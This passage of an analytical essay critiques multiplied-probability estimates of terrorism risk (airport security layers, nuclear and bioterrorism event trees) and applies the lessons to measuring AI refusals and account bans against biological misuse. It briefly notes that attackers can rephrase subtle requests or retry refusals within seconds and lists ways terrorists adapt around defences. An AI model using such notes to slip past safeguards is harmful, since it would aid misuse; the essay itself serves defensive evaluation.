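Stewart and Mueller attribute the 93.1% to "existing security measures", but the sixteen security layers alone stop 78.7% of attempts. The rest of the 93.1% comes from bombs that fail and aircraft that survive an explosion. In their model, 32.5% of attempts would succeed without security. Security cuts that to 6.9%, a 78.7% reduction.

The division isn't exact, because security may be partly responsible for defective bombs. A bomb-maker who has to build something small enough to hide from screeners will probably make more mistakes. The aircraft's strength has nothing to do with the TSA, yet it contributes more to the 93.1% than any other layer. Without it, the figure would be 86.1%.

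### The case for independence

The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. Stewart and Mueller admit that this may not hold everywhere, since passengers who know that an air marshal is aboard may be less willing to tackle a bomber. They think the assumption is mostly right, though, because a marshal on the flight doesn't affect how well the checkpoint or the dogs work, and they doubt that screeners slacken when behaviour detection officers are nearby. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (2013), which contains an earlier version of the model, Stewart and Mueller were more cautious and called for a more detailed study of how the layers interact.

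These examples address only the objection that one layer changes how another works. The covariance problem from the example of novices and skilled attackers remains, because a disciplined group that avoids informers may also be better at building and hiding a bomb.

Some of the layers are designed to affect each other. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how in *Aviation Security* (2017). Prescreening sorts passengers by risk, which determines how thoroughly the checkpoint examines them. Behaviour detection officers refer passengers for extra screening. Air marshals give priority to flights with a known or suspected terrorist on board. An attacker whom intelligence has missed will therefore tend to face a less thorough checkpoint and fewer marshals.

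PreCheck gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Stewart and Mueller estimate that it lowers the checkpoint's rate for low-risk passengers by nearly 40%, which would take it from 25% to about 15%. If the attacker has a clean record and qualifies, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 6.9% to 8.4%. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) explains that overall security can still improve even if some attackers exploit such a scheme, as long as the TSA spends the time it saves on screening everyone else.

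RAND, a research organisation, also warns that more layers are not always better, because some interfere with each other even though others reinforce each other. For instance, going through a checkpoint makes people agitated, which could hide the signs that behaviour detection officers look for.

### What the sensitivity tests can show

Stewart and Mueller also defend their result by arguing that it changes little when the inputs change. The last column below converts their published figures into the number of attacks that succeed.

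| Change to the inputs | Published risk reduction | Change in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | – |
| Rates of all sixteen security layers up by half | 97.3% | down 61% |
| Air marshals on 5% of flights instead of 20% | 93.0% | up 1% |
| Passengers stop 5% instead of 25% | 91.2% | up 27% |
| Checkpoint stops nobody | 90.1% | up 43% |
| Aircraft survives 25% of explosions instead of 50% | 89.6% | up 50% |
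| Rates of all layers before boarding halved | 85.6% | up 108% |

They conclude that the model is robust, since even large changes mostly move the total by no more than four percentage points. But a fall from 93.1% to 85.6% means that 14.4% of attacks succeed instead of 6.9%, so successes double. They assume for their cost calculations that an undeterred group attacks about once every six or seven years. At that rate, terrorists would bring down an airliner about once in 96 years at 93.1% and once in 46 years at 85.6%. (The 85.6% itself seems to be a slip. Their inputs give 87.1%, which still means 87% more successes.)

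They show the same habit in judging El Al, the Israeli airline, which interviews every passenger and puts marshals on every flight. They estimate that its methods would raise the 93.1% to between 96.6% and 98.3%, and doubt that an extra 3 to 5% is worth ten times the spending. That increase would prevent between half and three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, though it may well not be worth the money.

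Stewart and Mueller also test raising the rates of all the security layers at once, but never lowering them all. Halving all sixteen reduces the chance of stopping an attack to 84.3%, which means 2.3 times as many attacks succeed. It is quite possible that the rates are all too high, because the same two people judged most of them.

A more serious problem is that the tests can't show how much dependence between the layers matters. Stewart and Mueller argue that it wouldn't make much difference, because the total changes so little when they double or halve a rate. But each test changes some rates and then multiplies again, so every result in the table assumes independence. Correlation can change the total even when every rate stays the same.

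Suppose half of the groups are careful and half are careless. Intelligence, the task force, the checkpoint and defective bombs stop careless groups at double the published rates and never stop careful ones. The average rates are still 15%, 25%, 30% and 35%, and the other layers are unchanged. Then 12.5% of attacks succeed, so the risk reduction is 87.5%, which is smaller than it would be with independent layers and no checkpoint. With a milder split, where careful groups face half the published rates and careless groups one and a half times those rates, 8.3% of attacks succeed. Without any assumption about dependence, the eighteen rates are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 50% of attacks succeeding.

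In two places Stewart and Mueller do handle dependence properly, by changing several rates together or by using a conditional one. They reason that a lone attacker is harder for intelligence and police to find, but more likely to be caught at the checkpoint and much more likely to build a defective bomb. They halve the rates for intelligence and police, raise the checkpoint rate to 45% and the defective bomb rate to 80%, and get a risk reduction of 97.9%. The differences between lone attackers and groups largely cancel out. If half of all attackers were lone and half belonged to groups, 4.5% of attacks would succeed, while multiplying the average rates would give 4.6%.

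The other place concerns two men who tried to blow up airliners, one with a shoe bomb in 2001 and the other with an underwear bomb in 2009. Passengers and crew subdued both. If passengers mainly step in once a bomb has failed to explode, then passenger resistance and defective bombs stop the same attacks, and the product counts those attacks twice. Stewart and Mueller allow for this by lowering their estimate for passenger resistance to 5%, which gives the 91.2% in the table.

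How much the errors matter depends on the decision. Stewart and Mueller use the model to judge spending by removing one layer at a time and comparing the lost protection with the layer's cost. A dollar spent on air marshals to stop bombings buys about two cents of benefit, and a dollar spent on the task force buys 69 cents. If twice as many attacks succeed as the model estimates, and these layers stop the same proportion as before, the figures become about five cents and \$1.38. The task force would then be worth its cost, but the marshals still would not.

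### Attackers who change their plans

Jackson and LaTourrette, who both worked on the RAND study, published a list of six ways to adapt in 2015. Stewart and Mueller quote it, and the examples here are only illustrations:

- substitute another target or location, such as a railway station;
- substitute another tactic, such as a missile;
- hide from the defence or deceive it, for example with forged documents;
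- avoid the defence at the target, perhaps by using a staff entrance;
- attack the defence directly, by shooting the guards;
- absorb the effects of the defence, by sending several bombers and expecting to lose most of them.

Stewart and Mueller test two adaptations. In one, the group tricks an innocent passenger into carrying the bomb. Intelligence, the task force and the no-fly list then stop nobody, and the risk reduction falls to 88.6%. They argue that evading one layer can make the attack more likely to fail at another. An unwitting passenger can't set off the bomb, so it needs a timer or a pressure trigger, which makes it harder to build and hide. If the chance of a defective bomb rises from 35% to 50%, the risk reduction rises to 91.2%.

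The reply identifies a real effect, which multiplying fixed rates would miss. But even if 91.2% of attacks fail, the group does better than with its original plan, since 8.8% succeed instead of 6.9%. The bomb would have to be defective about 61% of the time before the trick stopped helping the group. A group that expected so many defects would presumably not use the trick.

The other test has an airport employee hand over the bomb after the checkpoint, as happened in 2016 with a Somali airliner, which survived the explosion. In the United States, workers have used their access to smuggle weapons and drugs into restricted areas and onto planes, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016). Stewart and Mueller assume that five layers stop nothing, add a random staff check that stops 5% of attacks, and report a risk reduction of 88.3%. Their figure seems to leave out the staff check; including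 it would give 88.9%. Screening every worker as thoroughly as passengers would raise the reduction to 91.8%.

They conclude that adaptive terrorists are unlikely to change their odds dramatically. But both adaptations raise the number of successes by 60% or more before any offsetting effect, and a group that could choose would take whichever worked best. The tests also leave out attacks with several bombers. If five bombers each had an independent 6.9% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 30%. In a real team, the bombers' chances would not be independent, which can help the defender because one informer may expose everyone. In 2006, British police stopped a plot to carry liquid explosives onto several transatlantic flights by arresting the plotters before they reached the airport.

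Stewart and Mueller acknowledge the most important adaptation, which is to attack something other than an airliner. They write that this would be the most sensible choice, since the number of places where a terrorist could kill people is "near infinite". Their 93.1% therefore describes the protection of airliners from one kind of attack, and gives little indication of how much harm the same group might do elsewhere.

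### Is the checkpoint rate right?

Checkpoint screening has the highest interdiction probability of any security layer, but experts disagree widely about how high it is. Stewart and Mueller cite Martonosi and Barnett (2006), who expected about 50%, and Fletcher, who estimated 75 to 85%. They also mention earlier covert tests in which screeners "often failed" to find hidden bombs.

In June 2015 Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported much worse results for ABC News. Undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Officials confirmed the figure to reporters for CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). Putting each estimate into the model, with everything else unchanged, gives:

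| Source of the checkpoint rate | Attacks stopped there | Attacks that succeed overall |
|---|---|---|
| Fletcher | 75–85% | 1.5–2.5% |
| Martonosi and Barnett | 50% | 5.0% |
| Stewart and Mueller | 30% | 6.9% |
| Covert tests of 2015 | 4% | 9.5% |

This one input can change the number of successes more than sixfold. But the 4% shouldn't simply replace the 30%. With only three detections in 70 tests, the true rate for such tests could plausibly be between 1% and 12%. The tests included weapons as well as bombs, and the testers may have known more about the checkpoints than a terrorist would. Nobody outside government can check this, because the official results are secret. The department's inspector general, Roth (2015), told Congress only that the tests had met government auditing standards. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, members also heard his finding that some layers of security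 were "simply missing", a possibility the eighteen rates don't separately account for. After a new round of tests in 2017, one congressman called the classified briefing "disturbing", as quoted in International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*.

Test results depend heavily on who runs the tests. In 2015 an outside contractor ran the TSA's own covert tests at airports where local staff had been running them, and screeners did worse. GAO concluded that the local results had probably overstated screeners' performance. That same year, screeners passed every part of their annual proficiency review on the first attempt nearly 95% of the time. The review tested whether they could carry out a pat-down or a bag search correctly, not whether they could find a carefully hidden bomb.

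### Deterrence without data

The 93.1% risk reduction applies only to groups that have already decided to attack. Stewart and Mueller estimate each layer's deterrent effect by a similar procedure, and including it raises the risk reduction to over 98%. Deterrence therefore prevents more than 70% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed despite the physical and investigative layers.

GAO's main criticism in 2017 was that nobody had measured this. The TSA had some data on whether four of the six measures GAO examined could detect threats, although not all of it was reliable. It had no such data for air marshals or behaviour detection, and none on whether any of the measures deterred attackers. Officials in the air marshal service pointed out that nobody had hijacked a US airliner since 2002, but they had no specific evidence that marshals were the reason. Others cited a 2014 article in an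 al-Qaeda magazine that advised attackers to avoid airports with a certain security measure. That is better evidence, but it suggests that the measure moves attacks to other airports rather than preventing them.

Researchers at a centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security suggested letting covert testers choose their own method of attack and recording what they avoid. According to GAO's website, the TSA studied from 2018 to 2021 how attackers change their plans in response to the defences they see, and GAO then closed its recommendation. Understanding such shifts may be the more realistic aim. Neeman (2017) argues in *Deterrence, Hardening and Displacement* that aviation security causes threats to shift temporarily.

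Mueller, a fellow at the Cato Institute, replied to GAO in a post for the think tank. He wrote that his and Stewart's book does exactly what the auditors wanted, since deterrence is central to its model. But the model's figure for deterrence is based on judgement, so it doesn't supply the missing measurement. More persuasively, he argued that if airport security were turning away large numbers of terrorists, they would be attacking restaurants and sports grounds instead, yet Islamist terrorists had killed only about six people a year in the United States since 2001. If he is right, there were few attackers to deter, and the rise from 93% to 98% prevents very little.

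### What carries over to AI misuse

Publishing every input is worth copying because it lets readers replace the 30% if they doubt it and find the arithmetic error in the 85.6%. It is also worth separating the attempts that barriers stop from those that would fail anyway. An analyst who counted the novices' low success rate in the laboratory trial as one of the AI safeguards would get a very high total before any safeguard had stopped anyone, just as the aircraft's strength raises the total for airport security.

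The PreCheck problem is likely to recur with AI. If an AI company relaxes its refusals for verified scientists, as some proposals recommend, an attacker who passes the identity check then faces weaker refusals. RAND's condition also applies, so the company has to use the resources it saves to watch everyone else more closely. AI companies should also expect their own staff to report better test results than outsiders do.

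Airport checkpoints have a physical advantage over AI safeguards. A bomber has to bring the bomb in person to a place the defenders have chosen, and one who is caught loses it and probably goes to prison. Stewart and Mueller can therefore reasonably model each layer as having one chance to stop an attempt, but the same simplification fails for AI refusals, because a user can retry within seconds.

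Aviation also has a much longer record. *Threats to Aviation*, a conference paper, compares attacks from 1970 to 2015 with the introduction of different security measures, and earlier research had linked metal detectors to a fall in hijackings. The TSA runs about 12,000 covert tests a year. Developers replace AI models so often that even a good record of one model's refusals soon goes out of date.

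Even in aviation, the record provides better evidence about single layers than about the whole chain. The shoe bomb, the liquid explosives plot and the underwear bomb all failed. If each had a 6.9% chance of success, all three would fail 81% of the time, and if each had a 14.4% chance, 63% of the time, so three failures are too few to tell the two rates apart. In 1999, a National Academies panel argued for estimating the whole security system's performance from thorough and realistic operational tests. At an airport, a tester with a mock bomb can go from the entrance to the aircraft door and meet several layers on the way. An AI company can test its own refusals and account bans this way, but it would need DNA suppliers and the police to cooperate to follow the same attempt through the later layers.

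## Event trees for nuclear and biological terrorism

Aviation analysts can study real bombers, but no terrorist group has ever exploded a nuclear weapon, and large biological attacks are too rare to show how often they succeed. Analysts therefore have to estimate the probability of success from the probabilities of individual steps, usually with an event tree. The tree starts with one event, such as a group's decision to attack, and splits at each later step into the things that could happen next. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole path.

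Engineers developed event trees for machines such as nuclear reactors, whose parts fail at fairly steady rates. Applying them to terrorists has caused two long arguments, one over a sceptic's estimate of the risk of nuclear terrorism and the other over a US government assessment of biological terrorism.

### Twenty barriers to a nuclear bomb

John Mueller, who also worked on the aviation model, made the sceptical estimate in a 2008 conference paper, *The Atomic Terrorist*. A group that wants to build a bomb has to get enough nuclear material, recruit people who can turn it into a weapon, keep the project secret, move the device to its target and set it off. Mueller divides the task into twenty barriers and assumes that failing at any of them ruins the plot.

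Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, quote his estimate as one in three billion. That fits twenty barriers with a one in three chance at each, because $3^{20}$ is about 3.5 billion. (Nineteen barriers would give one in 1.2 billion, and twenty-one would give one in 10.5 billion.) The answer depends almost entirely on the chance he assumes at each barrier:

| Chance of passing each barrier | Chance of passing all twenty |
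|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 1 million |
| 2 in 3 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 3 in 4 | 1 in 315 |
| 9 in 10 | 1 in 8 |

Few people could say with confidence whether a well-funded group has a one in three or a two in three chance of, say, smuggling a device across a border. Yet raising the estimate from one in three to two in three at every barrier makes success a million times more likely.

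Second attempts matter almost as much. If the group can try each barrier twice, and the tries are independent, its chance of passing each barrier rises from one in three to five in nine. Its chance of passing all twenty rises from one in 3.5 billion to about one in 127,000. Some failures, such as an arrest, would end the plot, but a group that fails to buy material from one seller can often look for another.

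Having twenty barriers also greatly magnifies the problem of mixing novices with skilled attackers. Suppose 99 of every 100 groups have a 50% chance of passing each barrier, and the other group has a 90% chance. The average at each barrier is 50.4%, so an analyst would hardly notice the skilled group. Multiplying the averages gives a one in 890,000 chance of passing all twenty. The true figure is about one in 820, because the skilled group accounts for nearly all the successes.

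Mueller would probably reply that no such group exists. In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) doubts that any terrorist group really wants nuclear weapons or is remotely capable of getting them, and calls the likelihood of success "vanishingly small". Evidence about actual groups could support or weaken that argument, but multiplying the assumed odds adds little to it, because choosing those odds already assumes the conclusion.

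### When one step becomes two

The analyst also chooses how many barriers to include. Suppose one analyst thinks a group with enough material has a 50% chance of building a working bomb. Another splits that step into recruiting a competent team and then building the bomb, and gives each a 50% chance. The combined chance falls to 25%, although nothing about the group has changed.

Splitting a task doesn't lower the product if each new probability is conditional on the steps before it. If 60% of groups can recruit a competent team, and 83% of those teams can build the bomb, the answer is still 50%. As the steps become smaller, their probabilities have to rise. For a task with an overall chance $q$, split into $n$ equally difficult steps, each step needs a chance of

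$$q^{1/n}$$

If a project has ten steps and a 50% chance of success overall, each step needs a 93% chance. An analyst can make any project look impossible by dividing it into smaller steps without raising the odds of each one. If Mueller had combined his barriers into ten larger ones and kept the odds at one in three for each, his answer would have been one in 59,000. If he had split each original barrier in two and kept the same odds, it would have been about one in 12 billion billion.

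The effect is strongest when two steps require the same ability. Suppose half of all groups have a good engineer and can manage both the design and the construction, while the rest can manage neither. Each step then has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying the two gives 25%, but half of all groups complete both steps.

The lower estimate from a detailed list may still be the more accurate one. Someone asked only whether terrorists could build a bomb may forget that they would also have to keep dozens of people quiet. A detailed list includes such obstacles. To check, the analyst can ask experts for the probability of several steps together and compare it with the product of their answers for the individual steps. If the two differ, the experts need to reconsider at least one of their answers.

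### Estimates nine orders of magnitude apart

Downes and Hobbs also cite Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, whose view is at the other extreme from Mueller's. In a 2004 book, Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack "more likely than not". The estimate by Matthew Bunn, another Harvard researcher, falls between the two. His 2006 event tree gave a 29% chance of an attack within ten years.

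Downes and Hobbs describe both extremes as annual probabilities, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Mueller's product is the chance that one attempt succeeds, while Allison's estimate covers the following decade. Allison's even chance over ten years is about 6.7% a year, and Bunn's figure is equivalent to 3.4% a year. If one group made one attempt a year, Mueller's and Allison's estimates would still differ by eight orders of magnitude, rather than nine.

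Downes and Hobbs argue that nobody has enough information to settle how likely nuclear terrorism is. Insurers can count past road accidents, and analysts of rarer events can start from the frequency of similar events and adjust it by judgement. But so few past events resemble nuclear terrorism that even an excellent analyst has almost nothing to start from. Downes and Hobbs call it a "virtual risk", a term from the risk scholar John Adams, and compare it to an invasion by hostile aliens. Astronomers can estimate that risk by multiplying factors such as the number of suitable planets and the chance of intelligent life on each, but they have no data for several of them.

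Bunn's model illustrates how little evidence is available. One of its inputs is a 20% chance that a group trying to buy nuclear material on the black market will succeed. Bunn acknowledges that this estimate is based on only two groups, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both tried and failed. Both would fail 96% of the time if the true chance of success were 2%, and 25% of the time if it were 50%, so the two failures are only weak evidence for the lower figure over the higher one.

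The groups also have little in common. Aum Shinrikyo was based largely in a rich country with working security services, while al-Qaeda operated across borders and sometimes in states that barely functioned. Downes and Hobbs object to giving such groups one set of probabilities and assuming they follow the same steps in the same order. They make a similar complaint about a 2005 survey in which 75% of respondents thought the black market was the most likely source of material. The answer means little unless the respondents had the same kind of group in mind.

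These objections are convincing for the absolute probability, but less so for comparisons. Halving the chance of success at any one step halves the overall chance, whatever the chances at the other steps, as long as the change doesn't affect later steps or drive the attacker to another route. Bunn concluded that governments should concentrate on securing nuclear material because nobody can build a bomb without it, and a reader can accept that advice without believing the 29% estimate.

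Downes and Hobbs also want analysts to keep using such models. They would have groups of experts fill in the same model, find where they disagree, and investigate why. Bunn had already invited readers to put in their own numbers. Downes and Hobbs also suggest models in which an attacker can move back and forth between stages and each policy changes the chances of moving. These would be more realistic, but they would need even more probabilities from the same meagre record, so their overall estimates would be no more reliable.

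### The reply from the Belfer Center

Allison (2009), of Harvard's Belfer Center, answers Mueller directly in *A Response to the Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*. He points out that almost all officials and experts regard nuclear terrorism as a real danger. He then compares it with the Cold War, when leaders thought a nuclear war unlikely but still concluded they must do everything feasible to prevent one. He writes that they had learned that risk is likelihood times consequences.

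This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a small probability is enough reason to do nothing. But the formula still needs a likelihood, so people who disagree about the likelihood will disagree just as much about the result. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, one attempt that must pass twenty barriers causes 0.00003 expected deaths if the chance of passing each barrier is one in three, 0.1 if it is one in two, and 317 if it is three in four. The first figure would justify almost no spending, and the last would justify a great deal. The formula also doesn't support doing everything feasible, since a feasible measure can cost more than the harm it prevents.

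The agreement among experts is also weak evidence. Mueller's book collects earlier predictions, including a 1960 claim that several nuclear weapons were certain to go off within ten years and a scientist's 1974 warning to expect a deadly nuclear explosion every four or five years. The failure of these forecasts is a reason to distrust confident alarm, but it doesn't establish the estimate of one in three billion.

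### The government's seventeen-stage tree

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a far larger event tree for its 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a 2008 review by a committee of the National Academies' National Research Council, describes the tree.

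The tree has seventeen stages. The first sets how often each of four kinds of attacker (international, state-sponsored and domestic organisations, and individuals or small groups) starts a plot. Later stages cover the target, the agent, and how the attackers obtain, produce, move and release it. The authorities have four chances to stop the plot, during acquisition, production, transport and the attack. The final stage covers whether anyone detects the release.

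Experts gave a probability for each branch, with a range showing their uncertainty. For each agent, a computer drew one value from every range, multiplied the values along each path, and combined the results with estimates of how many people would die. It repeated this 500 times.

For a single agent, the tree can have more than 35 million paths, and a typical path has a probability of around one in ten billion. Each path includes the attackers' choices, such as which kind of target they pick, and the computer adds the probabilities of all the paths together. Splitting one kind of target into two makes each resulting path less likely without changing the total. Mueller's product is similar in size to the probability of a typical path, but it should be compared with the total because it already represents the whole risk.

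#### Barriers that treat everyone alike

Some stages in the tree depend on earlier ones. The chance of stopping a plot during acquisition, for example, varies with the kind of attacker, the agent and the way they try to get it. But the chances of stopping a plot during production and the attack don't depend on any earlier stage, so in the tree a lone individual and a state-sponsored organisation have the same chance of getting past either stage.

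According to documents that DHS (2008) attached to its reply to the committee, an average of 64% of follow-up attacks evade all of the last three barriers if production takes place in the United States, and 56% do if it takes place abroad.

Assuming independence probably matters less here than in the running example, because these barriers are weak. If each of the three stops about 14% of attempts, which gives the 64%, the true share getting past all three must be between 59% and 86%, however the failures overlap. The true share is therefore at most about a third higher than the independent product. For the four AI barriers, the range was 0% to 18%, so the true share could be eleven times the product. Assuming independence may still give the wrong mix of attackers who get through, which matters if a state-sponsored group would kill many more people than a lone attacker.

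### Decisions modelled as chance

The committee's main objection was that the tree treats terrorists' decisions as random events. DHS asked experts how likely terrorists were to choose each target and agent, and entered the answers as fixed probabilities. The committee argued that these probabilities should be outputs of the analysis, because they depend on what terrorists want and what they know about the defences. An expert would have to work through the attackers' entire plan to predict one choice well.

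Fixed probabilities become misleading when the government changes its defences, because attackers can change their plans in response. Suppose a new vaccine makes one agent almost harmless. In the tree, the same share of attackers would still choose that agent, so the vaccine would appear to prevent nearly all the harm they would have caused. In reality, some of them would surely choose something else. Downes and Hobbs give an example from aviation, where metal detectors reduced hijackings but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassinations, which killed a similar number of people.

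DHS replied to a draft of the review before the final version appeared. It denied that the assessment had ignored intelligent adversaries. According to DHS (2008), intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and likely reasoning when they gave their probabilities, and one committee member had agreed at a meeting that this was possible. Briefing slides support part of the reply. DHS calculated the chance of choosing an agent by combining the intelligence experts' ranking with a score for how easy the agent was to acquire, how lethal it was and how stable it was:

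$$\text{selection probability} = \text{expert ranking}^{0.6} \times \text{agent characteristics}^{0.4}$$

The committee therefore went too far when it wrote that the probability of terrorists' decisions was independent of the consequences, since lethality was part of this score. Its criticism still holds in part, because the score was fixed. If scientists discovered that an agent was much more or less dangerous than they had thought, the number of deaths in the model would change, but the attackers' choices would not unless someone asked the experts again.

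#### What the department's experts defended

DHS also commissioned a defence of its methods from Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a terrorism research centre at the University of Southern California. They polled seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that probabilistic methods and event trees are useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations about relying on them alone and recommended adding other methods.

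The poll is evidence against the claim that nobody should use event trees for terrorism, which the committee came close to making at times. It doesn't show that DHS had used them well, because the specialists weren't necessarily familiar with the 2006 assessment and the pollsters therefore asked about the methods in general.

A stronger argument in Ezell and von Winterfeldt's accompanying note is that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, so experts can reasonably estimate terrorists' choices given today's defences. They add that comparing probabilities is easier than estimating absolute figures. Many people would agree that a radiological attack is more likely than a nuclear one, even if they couldn't put a number on either.

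But they also say that analysts must reassess the probabilities whenever the government introduces new defences, which largely concedes the committee's practical point. The 2006 tree could compare threats under existing defences, but it couldn't show what a new defence would achieve unless experts estimated the probabilities again.

### Planning for the worst attack

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* offers several ways to model attackers who make choices. The simplest is red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and look for ways around the defences. It can reveal weaknesses cheaply, but it doesn't show which defence gives the most protection for the money.

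Another option is a decision tree, in which events such as a technical failure are still left to chance, but the terrorists always choose the branch with the highest expected damage. The committee thought DHS could adapt its existing tree fairly quickly.

A third model adds the government's choices. The government first picks a set of defences $d$. The attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack $a$. The government then responds with the best measure $m$ that its earlier spending allows, such as distributing a vaccine it has already bought. The model looks for

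$$\min_d\,\max_a\,\min_m\,\bigl(D_{d,a} - M_{d,a,m}\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the expected damage before any response and $M$ is the damage that the response prevents. Limits on money and technology rule out some choices on both sides. The committee also described a game theory model, but noted that it couldn't yet compare whole sets of investments. It didn't claim that any of these models would be enough alone.

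DHS objected that this was worst-case planning. Terrorists could choose the most damaging attack only if they knew in advance what each one would do, which the government itself couldn't always predict even after years of modelling. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists *believe* each attack would achieve, and DHS had none. The committee accepted that its model was very conservative, but considered this good management.

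The department was right that planning for the worst case can misdirect money. In an invented example, attack X would kill 10,000 people and attack Y would kill 500, and the government can afford to halve the damage from only one of them. Under a worst-case model, it would always protect against X. But if only 2% of attackers are able and willing to attempt X and the rest attempt Y, protecting against X saves an average of 100 lives per attack, while protecting against Y saves 245. Protecting against X saves more lives only if more than about 5% of attackers would attempt it.

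So the committee's models replace the probability in this decision with the assumption that every attacker chooses X. This gives a useful upper limit on expected damage if the model includes every attack and its damage estimates are right. To estimate how much protection a defence is likely to provide, an analyst still has to judge how many attackers are that capable.

### More detail than the evidence supports

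DHS's event tree needed more than 3,000 probability distributions. The committee thought several of the stages split production into artificial categories and advised DHS to merge them. It also noted that three of the 28 agents accounted for about 80% of the probability of selection, which came largely from expert judgement. The size of the tree made it easy to overlook how much the ranking depended on those few judgements.

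The experts also struggled with conditional questions. DHS had planned to ask how likely attackers were to choose one option, then how likely they were to choose the next if they hadn't chosen the first, and so on. Instead, DHS let the experts divide the probability among all the options at once and converted the answers afterwards. Experts may have similar trouble estimating how likely attackers are to fool a DNA supplier, given that they have already got past an AI company's refusals and kept their account.

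DHS defended the ranges around each probability on the grounds that they showed officials how uncertain the ranking was. The committee replied by showing that DHS could have multiplied the average probabilities and got the same average result without the ranges or the 500 random draws.

Both were right about the tree as DHS built it, but the shortcut works only because the computer drew the probabilities at different stages independently. An expert's errors at different stages tend to be in the same direction, which raises the average of the products above the product of the averages, as in the cyberattack example. Independent draws also tend to make the final range too narrow, because a high value at one stage often offsets a low value at another. Merging stages, as the committee suggested, would reduce both problems.

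The complaint about excess detail is less justified for the assessment's model of contagious disease. DHS said the committee had reviewed a version planned for 2008, and that the 2006 assessment used this type of model for only six of the 28 agents.

### The formula for repeated attacks

The committee also accused DHS of mathematical errors, and one of them was real. After a successful attack, terrorists might attack again until someone stopped them. If each further attack succeeds with probability $\lambda$, the expected number of successful attacks is

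$$1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

The assessment gave a different formula, $1 + \lambda/(1+\lambda)^2$, and DHS's later correction was also wrong:

$$1 + \frac{\lambda}{(1-\lambda)^2}$$

At $\lambda = 0.9$, the right answer is 10, while the two wrong formulas give 1.25 and 91. The committee concluded that the errors could change the result by an order of magnitude.

DHS said the first formula was a typing error that it had never used, but admitted using the second in its calculations. With DHS's actual averages of 0.64 and 0.56, the second formula overstates the number of attacks by factors of 2.1 and 1.7. The committee had chosen 0.9 only as an illustration, so its order-of-magnitude figure didn't apply to the assessment.

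The other alleged errors were less serious. The committee said DHS had sampled the probabilities of competing options without properly reflecting their dependence. DHS explained that it had converted each set of options into a series of two-way choices, which guarantees that the probabilities add up to 100%. The committee also questioned the sampling technique. DHS conceded that it hadn't shown its 500 draws were enough for the technique to improve precision, but this wouldn't have biased the average.

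Even the right formula assumes that later attacks are as likely to succeed as the first. But the committee expected any detected attack to change every probability in the tree, as the attacks of September 2001 had changed American security. DHS would then have to estimate the inputs again before it could assess the next attack.

#### What a relative scale leaves out

DHS argued that its formula error had no effect on the published results because it had divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28 agents. This division cancels any error that multiplies every risk by the same factor. But the factor was larger for attacks with domestic production than for those with production abroad, so the error cancels exactly only if every agent has the same mix of the two. The factors differ by about a quarter, which probably wouldn't matter when comparing agents whose risks are far apart.

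Dividing by the total also removed information that officials would need to judge a defence. The committee imagined cheap detectors and better quarantine procedures that cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third. None of the published results would change, because each agent's share of the total would stay the same.

DHS replied that White House officials had wanted relative risks, and that it could easily restore the absolute figures. Relative figures are useful for deciding which agent to study first, and they avoid some of the false precision in Mueller's estimate. But if DHS restored the absolute figures, the formula error would no longer cancel out, and the assessment would overstate the risk from repeated attacks by about a factor of two.

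## What AI companies measure about refusals and account bans

Terrorism analysts had to ask experts for most of their probabilities because they had so few plots to study. An AI company can collect much more data, since it can log every request, block and ban, and test its own safeguards as often as it likes. The invented pass rates for the first two barriers in the running example, 18% and 45%, should therefore be the easiest to replace with real numbers.

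The companies' safety claims also depend on those numbers. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI changed their claims in 2025. They had said that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities, but began to say that their best models might have them and that safeguards would prevent misuse. By late 2026, companies and outside testers had published many figures about these safeguards, but the figures don't measure what a chained estimate requires.

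### Refusals on test prompts

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers separate tests using challenging prompts, fixed jailbreaks, and jailbreaks that take several messages. Tests like these measure how often a model responds safely to a particular list of prompts.

Outsiders run similar tests. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped with the virology test, describes its BioTIER benchmark in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). Experts with doctorates wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers. The first covers the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks companies should restrict. The second covers risky topics that verified researchers should be able to ask about, and the third covers harmless or borderline biology.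 Each model gets one score for refusing hazardous prompts and another for answering benign ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

These scores are useful for comparing models, but they aren't interdiction probabilities, because the test prompts aren't a sample of attackers' requests. Suppose a model refuses 98% of blunt requests and 60% of subtle ones. If nine out of ten test prompts are blunt, it refuses 94% of the test. If four out of five of the attackers' requests are subtle, the same model refuses only 68% of those. It then lets through 32% of the attackers' requests, more than five times the 6% it lets through on the test.

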